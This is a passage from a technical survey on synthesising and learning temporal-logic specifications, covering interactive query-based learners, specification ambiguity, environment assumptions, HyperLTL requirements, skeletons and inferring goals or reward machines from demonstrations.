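With ε and δ both at 5%, the first formula needs 74 sequences and the tenth needs 199. Both numbers are lower than the 360 random traces calculated earlier for 5.1 million candidates, because each set of sequences tests a single formula that the program has already chosen. A network can classify 74 sequences almost instantly, but few people would want to classify that many by hand. Random tests can also miss rare situations, such as a request that never gets a grant.

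The other replacement is to keep asking about traces that distinguish the remaining candidates until no such trace exists. The result is exact if the intended formula is among the candidates and the questions are answered correctly.

### Interactive systems

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, a tool for instructing a simulated robot. The user describes a task in words and demonstrates it once. LtlTalk then generates negative examples from two assumptions. The first is that the user stopped as soon as the task was complete, so cutting the demonstration short at any point gives a negative example. The second is that every action was necessary, so leaving out some actions gives one too. An optimiser looks for a limited number of formulas that fit the demonstration, the negative examples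 and the description.

In their example, the user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers the robot there to pick one up. LtlTalk finds four candidates:

- pick up one red item there
- pick up one item of any colour there
- pick up every red item there
- cross a wet tile first, then pick up every red item there

It then creates new worlds in which the candidates differ. The first world has only a green item, at (7,4). The robot picks it up and the user rejects this, which removes the second candidate. In the next world, the robot takes one of two red items without crossing water. The user accepts this, which removes the last two candidates. Two yes-or-no answers are the fewest that can always decide among four candidates.

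Gavran and colleagues report that LtlTalk learned most tasks in their tests from one example, with fewer than four interactions and in under 20 seconds. It also adds each new phrase to its grammar in a general form, so it can later interpret "take every triangle item from (4,0)" without another demonstration. But its assumptions can lead it to exclude the intended formula. If the user picks up two items and only one matters, LtlTalk labels a valid run as negative. It also handles only co-safe formulas, which some finite run can make permanently true, so it can represent errands but not a standing requirement such as G(r → g).

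Roy and Huang's learner keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It takes a smallest one as its hypothesis, picks a rival, and queries the label of a trace on which the two disagree. It then removes every formula that gets that trace wrong. If no trace separates the hypothesis from the rival, they are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without a query.

The learner can also ask for hints in ordinary language. In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The user says that a delivery is missing after a pickup, and the learner first searches the formulas that agree with this hint. It then asks about the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}. The user rejects it, which eliminates a formula that only requires a delivery at some point after each pickup. With the hint, the learner used 16 labelled traces in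 total, compared with 20 without it.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 formulas in 5,540 runs. When it compared all rival formulas, it always identified the target. It started with ten traces and needed an average of 6.2 more if traces could contain any sequence of events, or 2.5 more if they had to be possible in a given environment. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints never stopped the learner from identifying the target as long as it used them only to decide which rivals to try first.

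These numbers are surprisingly low, because singling out an arbitrary one of 5.1 million different formulas would take at least 23 yes-or-no answers in the worst case. Many of the candidates are presumably equivalent to each other, and the targets were common specification patterns, which may be easier to identify than most. The teacher was a program that always labelled traces correctly, so the experiments don't show how well the learner works with real users.

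Some people may find it easier to compare two runs than to judge one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces the membership queries of L∗ with questions about which of two sequences the teacher prefers, or whether she ranks them equally. Its algorithm, Remap, fills L∗'s table with variables instead of outputs. Remap merges two variables if the teacher ranks their sequences equally and orders them if she prefers one. A constraint solver then finds values that fit her answers.

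If runs are only good or bad, a designer who prefers one run to another reveals both labels, while one who ranks them equally reveals only that the labels match. With four grades, such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal, even a strict preference may leave several possible pairs of grades. If two runs have the same inputs but different outputs, ranking them equally also shows that the designer doesn't care which output the system gives.

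Remap identifies the smallest correct machine with a polynomial number of questions. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on reward machines, automata that define rewards in reinforcement learning, and it learned correctly from teachers with consistent preferences. Remap still needs equivalence queries, and the theory assumes that the teacher supplies the right output for each counterexample. Random testing can replace those queries, but the guarantee then becomes approximate.

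### Formulas drafted by language models

A language model can translate a description into a formula so that the user doesn't have to write one. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that such translation has recently become popular, and that some of this work aims to guarantee that the translation is correct. But the description can still be ambiguous. For example, "Every request gets a grant" could mean G(r → g) or G(r → F g).

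*Natural Synthesis* (2026) tests reasoning models on turning a description into a circuit. In one version, the model first drafts a temporal-logic specification and then writes a circuit for it. In the other, it writes the circuit directly. The researchers check the circuits against both the model's draft and a correct specification they wrote by hand. Only the second check can expose a mistake in the draft, for the same reason that a model checker couldn't reject the function that always grants.

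A designer who relies on a model usually has no handwritten formula to compare with its output. She could ask the model for several drafts and use a solver to find traces on which they differ. For the two readings above, the completed run {r}, {g} distinguishes them, since it satisfies only G(r → F g). But this method only finds ambiguities on which the drafts differ. Both formulas allow unrequested grants, so comparing them would not raise a question about such grants, even if the designer wanted to forbid them.

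A language model can also answer the questions itself. In *L∗LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025) let one answer membership queries about a task described in words, and combine its answers with expert demonstrations. They report that this greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed to learn an automaton. The answers still depend on how the model interprets the description, so a misreading can eliminate the automaton the user wanted.

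### How reliably people read formulas

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 answers from students and researchers in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The questions used simple scenes, such as a panel with three coloured lights. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Does this trace satisfy this formula? | Describe a formula in English | Write a formula |
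|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course that used finite-trace LTL, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logics | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Undergraduates before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups had between 18 and 31 respondents and didn't all get the same questions, so comparisons between rows are unreliable. The symposium attendees were also short of time. Within each row, however, matching a trace to a formula was the easiest of the three tasks, and writing a formula was the hardest.

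This supports asking people about traces, but the study didn't test membership queries. Someone who answers one compares a trace with what she wants and needn't read a formula. The task in the middle column is closer to an equivalence query, where she has to work out what a proposed formula means. Even the groups that knew the logic got about one in six to one in five of those answers wrong.

Some of the mistakes leave exactly the kind of gap that a well-chosen trace exposes. Asked to write "red is on exactly once", 14 people gave

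F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

which requires a last red step but doesn't forbid earlier ones. The formula is true of {red}, {red}, {}, which its author would presumably reject. For "red cannot stay on for three steps in a row", eleven answers were G ¬X X X red. This forbids red at every step from the fourth on, so it excludes a run with a single red light at the fourth step, which the author would presumably accept. Among the novices, the most common error that Greenman and colleagues could classify was a missing or wrongly assumed G, as when someone writes r → g and means G(r → g).

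Free-form questions can also be ambiguous. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that lets laypeople search for moments in an agent's behaviour. Its designers considered general finite-trace LTL too hard to teach, but found that people's own questions were often too ambiguous for a formal system. They settled on a form in which users specify a start, an end and an optional condition in between.

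### Wrong answers and repair

Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle always answers correctly. If it doesn't, a learner that discards every candidate inconsistent with an answer can permanently eliminate the intended one. With the 64 functions and six single-label questions, the learner can't detect the error, because every combination of six answers fits exactly one function. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the learner returns the wrong function 26% of the time.

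Asking each question three times and taking the majority brings this down to about 4%, but requires 18 questions. This assumes the errors are independent slips. Someone who misunderstands what a trace shows will probably give the same wrong answer three times. Asking about longer, overlapping traces can also catch slips, since two answers may then contradict each other. When no candidate is left, either an answer was wrong or the class was too small, and it takes more questions to tell which.

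Greenman and colleagues suggest changes to the tools that read formulas. A tool could show example traces that a formula allows, list the trace lengths it accepts, or mark what it requires at each step. It could also warn about typical mistakes, such as a G on the left of U, and ask the user to confirm that she meant what she wrote. They base these ideas on the errors they found, but didn't test whether the warnings help.

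A correct counterexample also does not determine how to change the formula. In *A Non-monotonic Theory of Oracle-guided Inductive Synthesis*, Alrajeh, Jha and Seshia describe how a learner of LTL specifications can either discard its candidate and start again from all the examples, or keep the candidate and add another formula. They argue that starting again forces users to abandon work they have based on the old specification.

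A learner can correct a candidate specification that allows too much by adding a formula. For example, if the candidate is G(r → F g) and the designer rejects the run {r}, {g}, the learner can add G(r → g). If the candidate allows too little, the learner has to withdraw part of what it had concluded. When the candidate is G(r ↔ g) and the designer accepts the run {g}, no additional formula can make that run acceptable. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore set out to compare learners that only add formulas with learners that can also withdraw conclusions.

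## Which additions to a specification remove the ambiguity?

Besides giving examples and answering questions, a designer can try to narrow the choice of function by adding to the specification more formulas, assumptions about the environment, a ranking of the possible systems, or conditions that relate different runs to each other. One extra formula can reduce the functions that realise G(r → g) to a single one, but an assumption increases their number.

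### More formulas

Adding a formula can only rule out functions, because the system must still satisfy the old requirements. G(¬r → ¬g) forbids grants at steps without a request. Together with G(r → g), it is equivalent to G(r ↔ g), so only the function that copies r to g remains.

The arbiter needs more than this. To exclude unrequested grants, *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* adds the three requirements from the Strix website mentioned earlier. For each client i, they are:

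- rᵢ R ¬gᵢ
- G((gᵢ ∧ X(¬rᵢ ∧ ¬gᵢ)) → X(rᵢ R ¬gᵢ))
- G((gᵢ ∧ G ¬rᵢ) → F ¬gᵢ)

The operator R means "release", and φ R ψ requires ψ to hold at every step up to and including the first one where φ holds, or forever if φ never does. The first requirement therefore forbids grants before a client's first request. Under the second, a client whose grant has ended gets no other until it makes a new request. The third forbids holding a grant forever when the client never makes another request.

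The nine-state machine that Strix then returns is correct, but the paper describes it as more complex than necessary. Four states are enough, one for each combination of waiting clients (neither, client 1, client 2 or both). The four-state machine grants a waiting client's request at the next step and serves client 1 first if both are waiting. If a client repeats its request during its own grant, that grant answers the new request too.

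The first requirement also unintentionally forbids a grant in the same step as a client's first request, because of the words "up to and including". The natural arbiter, which SynthLearn built from two example traces, gives such grants, so the added formulas exclude it. The requirement would do no harm in a Moore machine, where the output can't react to the current request anyway.

Infinitely many functions remain. For example, the arbiter can wait a hundred steps before it answers a request, or keep a grant on for a hundred steps afterwards. To leave only one function, the designer can add outputs that represent the machine's states and write one formula for each transition. For an arbiter with three states and four input letters, that takes twelve formulas, plus one for the initial state. This works for every Mealy machine, but the designer has to design the machine before she can write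 the formulas.

An added requirement can also make a specification unrealisable. In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) suggest changing the arbiter's response requirements to G(r₁ ↔ F g₁) and G(r₂ ↔ F g₂) to discourage unrequested grants. But F g₁ is true if client 1 gets a grant now or at any later step. If client 1 makes no request at some step, the first formula therefore forbids all grants to client 1 from then on. If client 1 makes a request later, the formula also requires a grant, so no system can satisfy it for every sequence of requests.

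### Assumptions about the environment

Some requirements are realisable only if the environment cooperates. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter that may give a grant only when an extra input, a, is true. If a stays false forever, the arbiter can't answer any requests. The designer can add the assumption G F a (a is true infinitely often), which gives the specification the form "assumption → guarantee".

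Making a guarantee conditional on an assumption admits more functions than the guarantee alone. Suppose the designer weakens G(r → g) to ¬r → G(r → g), which assumes that no request arrives at the first step. Seven of the 14 histories up to the third step begin with a request, and these can now have either label. Four of them previously had to be labelled as grants, so the number of free labels rises from seven to eleven and the number of functions from 128 to 2,048. If the assumption is true, the additional functions do no harm, because they break the guarantee only on inputs that never arrive.

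It can do harm when the system has some influence over whether the assumption is true. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided none of his players gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring one himself. Their formal example is

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

Here W ("weak until") is like U, except that its right-hand side need never become true. The assumption is that the environment keeps making requests but always waits for a grant before making another. The guarantee is a grant one step after every request.

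A system can realise this formula by never granting anything. After its first request, the environment breaks the second assumption if it makes another request without a grant, and breaks the first if it makes no more requests, so the implication is true in both cases.

#### Stricter readings of the implication

Synthesis for GR(1), the restricted class of formulas described earlier, uses a stricter implication, under which the system must not violate its guarantees before the environment violates its assumptions (Ehlers and Raman, 2014, *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*). *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) explains that the system must obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. Only the guarantees about what happens infinitely often depend on the environment meeting all its assumptions.

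This rules out the system that never grants, because the first missing grant breaks a step-by-step rule before the environment has broken any of its own. But Bloem and colleagues show that the problem returns if the guarantee is G(r → F g), because no finite prefix violates that formula and so the system never breaks its guarantee first.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a small maze. Each has to keep visiting two opposite corners, and both must go through the same narrow passage. The tool slugs had to produce a strategy for one robot, on the assumption that the other would keep reaching its corners. In that strategy, the first robot parks in one of the other's corners or blocks the passage forever. This makes the assumption false, so the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

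Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that after every finite run, the environment still has some way to meet its "infinitely often" assumptions. In the request example, a system that never grants fails this condition, because after the first request the environment can't make another without breaking the rules. Their algorithm has the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. In the maze, it produces a strategy in which the controlled robot waits for the other robot to reach its corner before moving on, so both can keep visiting their corners.

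LTL can't express non-conflictingness, because this property depends on what could have happened on other branches of the execution tree. Even with non-conflictingness as a requirement, many functions satisfy the specification. In the request example with the guarantee G(r → F g), the system may still take a hundred steps to answer each request.

#### Choosing better assumptions

A designer can also test in advance whether the environment can fulfil an assumption whatever the system does, which is a guideline Bloem and colleagues describe. The test is an ordinary realisability check with the roles of system and environment swapped. G F a passes. The assumption in the request example fails because the environment needs to receive grants to fulfil it. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions that the environment can realise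 and that make an unrealisable specification realisable.

Another approach, in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016), compares strategies by the input sequences on which they succeed. A strategy that never grants satisfies G(r → X g) only when no request arrives. The comparison favours a strategy that grants in the step after every request, because it satisfies the formula on all inputs.

Even an assumption that the system can't influence may cause problems if it is false. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system whose specification requires its guarantees only if there are fewer than 100 planes. When 100 or more arrive, the specification is satisfied whatever the system does, so the system may stop serving planes altogether. Some methods therefore require the system to tolerate a limited number of violations, or to keep its guarantees as far as possible. Bloem and colleagues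 argue that each method they survey fails to meet at least one of their goals.

Ehlers and Raman recommend a simpler check: delete each assumption in turn and see whether the specification is still realisable. If it is, the assumption was unnecessary, and the designer may have added it to support a guarantee that she then wrote incorrectly.

### Preferences among systems

A designer can tell the tool which functions to prefer instead of ruling some out. A common preference is for the smallest machine. In bounded synthesis, as Finkbeiner and Klein present it, a SAT solver looks for a machine with a given number of states.

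The method builds an automaton for the negated formula. If a trace violates the formula, the automaton has a run on it that visits certain bad states infinitely often. The solver must find the machine's outputs and transitions, plus a number for every reachable combination of machine state and automaton state. These numbers may never fall from one step to the next and must rise at each bad state. A loop through a bad state would require the numbers to rise forever, so the numbering exists only if every run of the machine satisfies the formula.

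Finkbeiner and Klein also describe a version that minimises the number of cycles, which are loops that pass through no state twice. For one component of a bus controller, ordinary game-based synthesis gave 14 states and 61 cycles. Minimising the states gave 7 states and 19 cycles. Minimising the cycles as well gave a machine with 7 states and 7 cycles, which is easier to inspect than the other two.

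For the arbiter, the machine with the fewest states and cycles is the round-robin one, with two states and one cycle. It is so small because it ignores the requests. A round-robin arbiter that starts with client 1 also ties with one that starts with client 2. For some specifications, no machine has both the fewest states and the fewest cycles, so the designer must decide which matters more.

#### Scores for behaviour

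The preference can concern behaviour instead of size. Bloem and colleagues suggest penalising each unnecessary grant, a step where gᵢ is true and rᵢ is false. Among functions that satisfy G(r → g), only copying r to g has a total penalty of zero on every input, so minimising the total gives the same result as adding G(¬r → ¬g).

However, one of the methods minimises the average cost per step over an infinite run, which finitely many steps don't affect. A function that grants at each of the first million steps and copies from then on also has an average cost of zero, so infinitely many functions share the minimum.

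For the arbiter, the best score can also conflict with what the designer wants. Suppose both clients make a request, client 1 gets its grant, and client 2 then withdraws its request. The arbiter must still give client 2 a grant, which will count as unnecessary unless client 2 asks again first. An arbiter that waits up to n steps before giving this grant gives at most about one unnecessary grant every n steps, and its score keeps improving as n grows. Bloem and colleagues proposed this measure for a specification that requires immediate grants, where this problem doesn't arise.

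*Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) presents a method for handling conflicting requirements, such as those of a robot that can't complete all its tasks safely. The method divides requirements into hard ones, which the system must satisfy, and soft ones. A soft requirement G φ scores highest if φ is always true, lower if φ is true only from some step on, lower again if φ is true infinitely often, and lowest if φ is true only finitely often. A MaxSAT solver looks for the best machine within a size limit, which the program raises step by step.

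We can apply their scale to the arbiter, with its formula as the hard requirement and G(gᵢ → rᵢ) as a soft one for each client. No arbiter can guarantee that client 1's unrequested grants ever stop. The environment can keep both requests active until client 2 gets a grant, then withdraw client 1's request until client 1 gets one, and repeat this forever. The same is true for client 2. The best score any arbiter can guarantee is therefore "infinitely often". The round-robin arbiter achieves it, because each client goes without a grant at every second step. The natural arbiter gets the same score, and a search that starts with small machines would find the round-robin arbiter first.

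### Requirements that compare runs

The designer objects that the round-robin arbiter ignores requests, but no LTL formula can express this objection. For any run of that arbiter, another arbiter produces the same run but reacts to requests in other runs. An LTL formula that all these other arbiters realise must therefore also hold on every run of the round-robin arbiter. A requirement that excludes the round-robin arbiter for ignoring requests has to compare several runs of the same system, which makes it a hyperproperty.

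Michael Clarkson, Bernd Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced the logic HyperLTL for this purpose in 2014. It adds the quantifiers ∀π ("for every trace π of the system") and ∃π ("for some trace π of the system") to LTL. In the formulas below, r and g refer to trace π, while r′ and g′ refer to trace π′. "Equal inputs give equal outputs" becomes

∀π ∀π′. G(r ↔ r′) → G(g ↔ g′)

Every deterministic machine satisfies this condition, so adding it to a specification doesn't rule out any functions. The two-copy check described earlier makes the same comparison across all traces that the specification allows. That check can fail because different traces may come from different functions.

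The requirement that some output depends on r₁ is more selective:

∃π ∃π′. G(r₂ ↔ r₂′) ∧ F ¬((g₁ ↔ g₁′) ∧ (g₂ ↔ g₂′))

The added requirement is that two runs have the same requests from client 2 but different grants, so the difference must come from client 1's requests. The round-robin arbiter gives the same grants in every run, so this requirement excludes it.

But a slightly changed round-robin arbiter satisfies the requirement. It starts with client 1 if client 1 makes a request at the first step, and with client 2 otherwise. In both cases it then alternates forever. In the running example, requiring g to depend on r removes only one of the infinitely many functions that realise G(r → g), the one that always grants.

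A stronger comparison can single out one function. Suppose that whenever the inputs of two runs first differ, their outputs must differ at the same step:

∀π ∀π′. (r ↔ r′) W ¬((r ↔ r′) ∨ (g ↔ g′))

After any history, G(r → g) requires a grant if a request comes next, so there can be no grant if no request comes. The only remaining behavior is to copy r to g. In this case, though, G(r ↔ g) gives the same result and is much easier to read.

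Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a related idea called non-vacuity, under which a system should satisfy the specification but not a stronger version of it. The round-robin arbiter satisfies G F g₁, which is stronger than G(r₁ → F g₁) because it requires grants even without requests. The designer can exclude systems that satisfy G F g₁ by requiring some run in which grants to client 1 eventually stop, written ∃π. F G ¬g₁. This requirement also excludes the machine in which the first step determines who starts. It still allows an arbiter that grants only on request if the first hundred steps are idle and otherwise alternates forever.

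The additional expressive power makes synthesis harder. Finkbeiner, Christopher Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that synthesis from HyperLTL is undecidable in general. It is decidable for formulas with any number of ∃ quantifiers followed by a single ∀. The arbiter formula combined with either of the two ∃ requirements above has this form.

### Marking what the formula leaves open

A tool can also show the designer where her specification is ambiguous and let her decide how to resolve it. In *Synthesizing Skeletons for Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2016) propose that synthesis tools return a skeleton along with the implementation. A skeleton is a machine that marks each output as true, false or open at each step. An output is true or false if it has that value at that step in every trace that satisfies the formula and has the given inputs, and open if both values occur among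 those traces.

The example begins with an arbiter whose only requirement is mutual exclusion. A synthesis tool can return a machine that never grants, and its skeleton has a single state in which both outputs are open. If the designer forbids grants at the first step, the same implementation still works, but the skeleton now shows the first outputs as fixed. If she then requires a grant to client 1 one step after each of its requests, the skeleton marks those grants as true and, because of mutual exclusion, marks client 2's output at the same steps as false. After the first step, both outputs stay open whenever client 1 made no request one step earlier.

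The table shows the skeletons for four formulas from the running example, adapted to the Mealy convention.

| Formula | g when a request arrives | g at an idle step |
|---|---|---|
| G(r ↔ g) | true | false |
| G(r → g) | true | open |
| G(r → F g) | open | open |
| G(g ↔ X g) | open | open |

The second row shows the designer exactly where she still has a choice. The last two rows are identical, although infinitely many functions realise G(r → F g) and only four realise G(g ↔ X g). A skeleton marks each output separately, so it doesn't show when one choice determines another. The skeleton for the arbiter's core formula also leaves every output open, so it doesn't even show the rule against granting both clients at once.

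#### How to build a skeleton

Finkbeiner and Torfah first show how to check a proposed skeleton. They define an automaton that detects any output marked open when the formula fixes it, or marked fixed when the formula leaves it open. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the check needs only exponential memory because it can explore the automaton without building all of it.

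Deriving the skeleton directly from this automaton would require a deterministic version, whose size can be triply exponential. Finkbeiner and Torfah use Angluin's L∗ algorithm instead. It uses membership queries to check whether a finite sequence of marks already contains an error, and equivalence queries to check whether a proposed skeleton is correct. A program answers both kinds of query from the formula, so the designer doesn't have to. Learning takes time polynomial in the size of the smallest skeleton, but each answer can require exponential memory.

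Some formulas have no skeleton. For (g ∨ X r) ∧ X G ¬g, the first output is open if a request follows at the second step and must be true if none does, so a machine can't choose the right mark before the second input arrives. Finkbeiner and Torfah state that every formula has a unique smallest skeleton, but their proof only shows that two smallest skeletons for the same formula must be identical. Their algorithm does detect formulas that have no skeleton.

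#### Skeletons and coverage

Kress-Gazit and Torfah also describe coverage analysis, which starts from a finished machine and changes one output in one state. If the machine then violates the formula, the formula covers that output. This is easy to test, but the result depends on the tool's other choices.

In the round-robin arbiter, the formula covers every output. If g₁ is removed from its state, client 1 never gets a grant, and if g₂ is added there, mutual exclusion fails. The same happens in the other state, with the clients swapped. Coverage analysis would therefore find no freedom in the outputs, even though every output in the skeleton is open. Kress-Gazit and Torfah mention a variant that looks for changes to several states at once, which can reveal these dependencies between outputs.

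### Explaining a system step by step

In *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) build the system in steps that the designer can follow. Their program starts with a few requirements and a simple machine, then adds the other requirements one at a time. If the current machine violates a new requirement, the program repairs the machine with as few changes as possible. A change either gives a state new outputs or redirects a transition. For each group of changes, the program shows a counterexample trace to explain why they were necessary.

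Their main example starts with the round-robin arbiter and adds a requirement against unrequested grants. The machines follow the Moore convention, so a grant comes at least one step after the request. The repair has four stages:

1. The arbiter grants the resource to client 1 even if nobody has asked. The program removes this grant and lets the machine stay in its initial state while there are no requests.
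2. A request by client 1 alone now gets no grant. The program adds a state that serves client 1.
3. If both clients make a request at the same time, only client 2 gets a grant. The program adds another state for this case.
4. If the two clients take turns making requests, client 1 still gets no grant. The program redirects two more transitions.

For a fixed number of changes, searching for a repair takes time polynomial in the size of the machine. This can be much faster than synthesising a new machine, but the time grows exponentially with the number of changes.

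Like a model checker's counterexamples, these traces can't reveal a missing requirement. The designer may still notice it, because the program shows her a complete machine at each stage. For example, after entering only the core requirements, she sees the round-robin arbiter and can recognise that she also needs to forbid unrequested grants.

Changing the current machine as little as possible is also a preference among functions, and the result depends on the starting machine. Suppose the designer adds G(r → g) to an empty specification. If the current machine never grants, the smallest repair under the Mealy convention is to grant only when there is a request, which gives the copying function. If the current machine always grants, it already satisfies the new requirement, so the program leaves it unchanged.

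## What changes when the traces are an agent's demonstrations?

An observer who watches an agent pursue a goal gets unlabelled traces of the situations the agent was in and the actions it chose, and she wants to know which goal explains them. She has no negative examples, and some of her traces may show failed attempts. But she knows the environment, so she also knows what the agent could have done instead. If a robot takes a detour around a puddle when a straight path was available, that is evidence that staying dry is one of its goals. When there are no puddles near its route, however, the robot moves the same way with or without that goal, because behaviour depends on the environment as well as the goal.

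The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it is a randomised input-output function with states as inputs and actions as outputs. The question in earlier sections was how many functions fit a formula. Here, even an observer who knows the whole function still has to work out which goal it serves.

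In inverse reinforcement learning, this is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Assuming the agent acts optimally isn't enough to solve it, because every demonstration is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*.

### Scoring a formula against chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia look for the formula with the highest product of two numbers, its prior probability and the probability that an agent pursuing it would have produced the demonstrations. To compute the second number, they assume that the agent is as random as its success rate allows. This is the principle of maximum causal entropy. For traces of a fixed length, the calculation runs as follows:

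1. Give a completed trace the value θ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Work backwards from the end. Where the environment moves, take the average value of the possible outcomes. Where the agent moves, take the logarithm of the sum of e^value over its actions, a soft version of the maximum.
3. Let the agent choose each action with probability e^(value after the action − value before it).
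4. Adjust θ until this agent satisfies the formula as often as the demonstrator did.
5. Multiply the probabilities of the demonstrated actions.

The score is the logarithm of the result divided by the corresponding result for the formula "true", which describes an agent that acts completely at random.

In a small grid, an agent starts at (0,0) and makes four moves, each one step right (R) or up (U), so it has 16 possible paths. The tile at (1,1) is lava, and the yellow tile at (2,2) is a charger. The observer sees one demonstration, RRUU, which goes around the lava to the charger. In an environment without slips, the model assigns the same probability to every path that satisfies the formula. If all demonstrations satisfy the formula, the other paths get probability zero.

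| Formula | Paths that satisfy it | Probability of RRUU, relative to "true" |
|---|---|---|
| true | 16 | 1 |
| don't end at (0,4) | 15 | 1.07 |
| G ¬lava | 8 | 2 |
| F yellow | 6 | 2.7 |
| F yellow ∧ G ¬lava | 2 | 8 |
| take exactly the path RRUU | 1 | 16 |

The demonstration satisfies all six formulas, but this is almost no evidence for the second, because 15 of the 16 random paths would satisfy it too. The comparison with chance counts against formulas that are too easy to satisfy. Negative examples do the same in learning from labelled traces, where the formula "true" fits any set of positive traces.

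It doesn't prevent overfitting, since the formula that describes only this path ranks first. A second demonstration, UURR, corrects this. Together, the two demonstrations are 64 times as probable under F yellow ∧ G ¬lava as under "true", but only about 4 times as probable under the single-path formula. With only one or two demonstrations, the prior matters a great deal, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to choose it.

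When some demonstrations fail, the score in a grid without slips depends on how far the success rate p differs from the chance rate q. For N demonstrations, it is

N × (p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)))

A random agent reaches the yellow tile in 6 of 16 cases. If the demonstrator reaches it at the same rate, in 3 of 8 attempts, then p equals q, θ is zero, and F yellow scores no better than "true". If the demonstrator succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, the model makes each successful path 15 times as likely as each unsuccessful one, and F yellow scores about 6.

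### Slips and failed demonstrations

The causal model matters when actions can have unintended results. An earlier model by the same group, based on ordinary maximum entropy, in effect let the agent choose its actions as if it knew in advance whether it would slip. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compare the two models on a single failed demonstration, in which wind pushes the agent off course as it heads for a yellow tile. Under the causal model, "reach yellow and avoid red" is more than three times as likely as either half alone or the trivial specification "true". The earlier model ranks the combined goal last. A demonstration can therefore reveal a goal that the agent never achieved, if the observer's model distinguishes what the agent tried to do from what happened to it.

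Their main experiment uses an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent slips to the left with probability 1/32. The task is to reach a charger within ten steps, avoid lava and, after stepping in water, dry off before charging. The observer gets six unlabeled demonstrations, one of which fails because repeated slips leave no time to dry off.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| true | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| recharge | 5 |
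| don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| all three | 27 |

The full task scores 12 points higher than the runner-up, so the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as likely under the full task. Scores can't fall below zero in the grid without slips. Here, "avoid lava" presumably scores so badly because an agent with no other aim would have stayed farther from the lava than the demonstrator did.

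A direct calculation would have to cover about a billion combinations of actions and slips. The program avoids this by merging branches that don't affect the outcome, which leaves 577 nodes for the full task. But it scored only eight candidates, all written by researchers who knew the answer. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call the choice of candidates an open problem. L∗LM, described earlier, is a newer method that also learns from demonstrations.

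### Reward machines

A reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are numbers. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses one to reward a car for reaching its destination after obeying the right-of-way rules. The car must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads, and must not stop on priority roads. At each step the machine takes as input which propositions are true, and its state records whether the car is on a priority road, is driving on an ordinary road, is stopped, or has broken a rule.

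This memory lets the reward depend on the past. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that once the machine's state counts as part of the situation, the reward depends only on the present, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms apply. A reward machine can also give partial credit, which a formula that is either true or false can't.

In Xu and colleagues' setting, the learner receives the rewards. It guesses the smallest machine that fits the episodes so far and treats any episode whose rewards contradict the guess as a counterexample. Even with visible rewards, the learner can't always identify a single machine. Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same rewards because they differ only on sequences of events that the environment doesn't permit.

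### Recovering a machine from behaviour

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) consider an observer who sees neither the rewards nor the reward machine's state. In one example, a robot patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. The direction it takes from a given square depends on which rooms it has already visited.

The observer can use this to discover the machine's states. Suppose the robot stands on the same square after two different histories of rooms, but its probabilities of choosing each action differ. Only a difference in the machine's state can explain this. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and uses a SAT solver to find the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states. A separate step then finds rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal for that machine.

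The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and which label (here, which room) belongs to each state.
- The agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for random actions. Rewards t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as immediate ones, where γ < 1 is the discount factor.
- The observer knows an upper bound u on the number of machine states.
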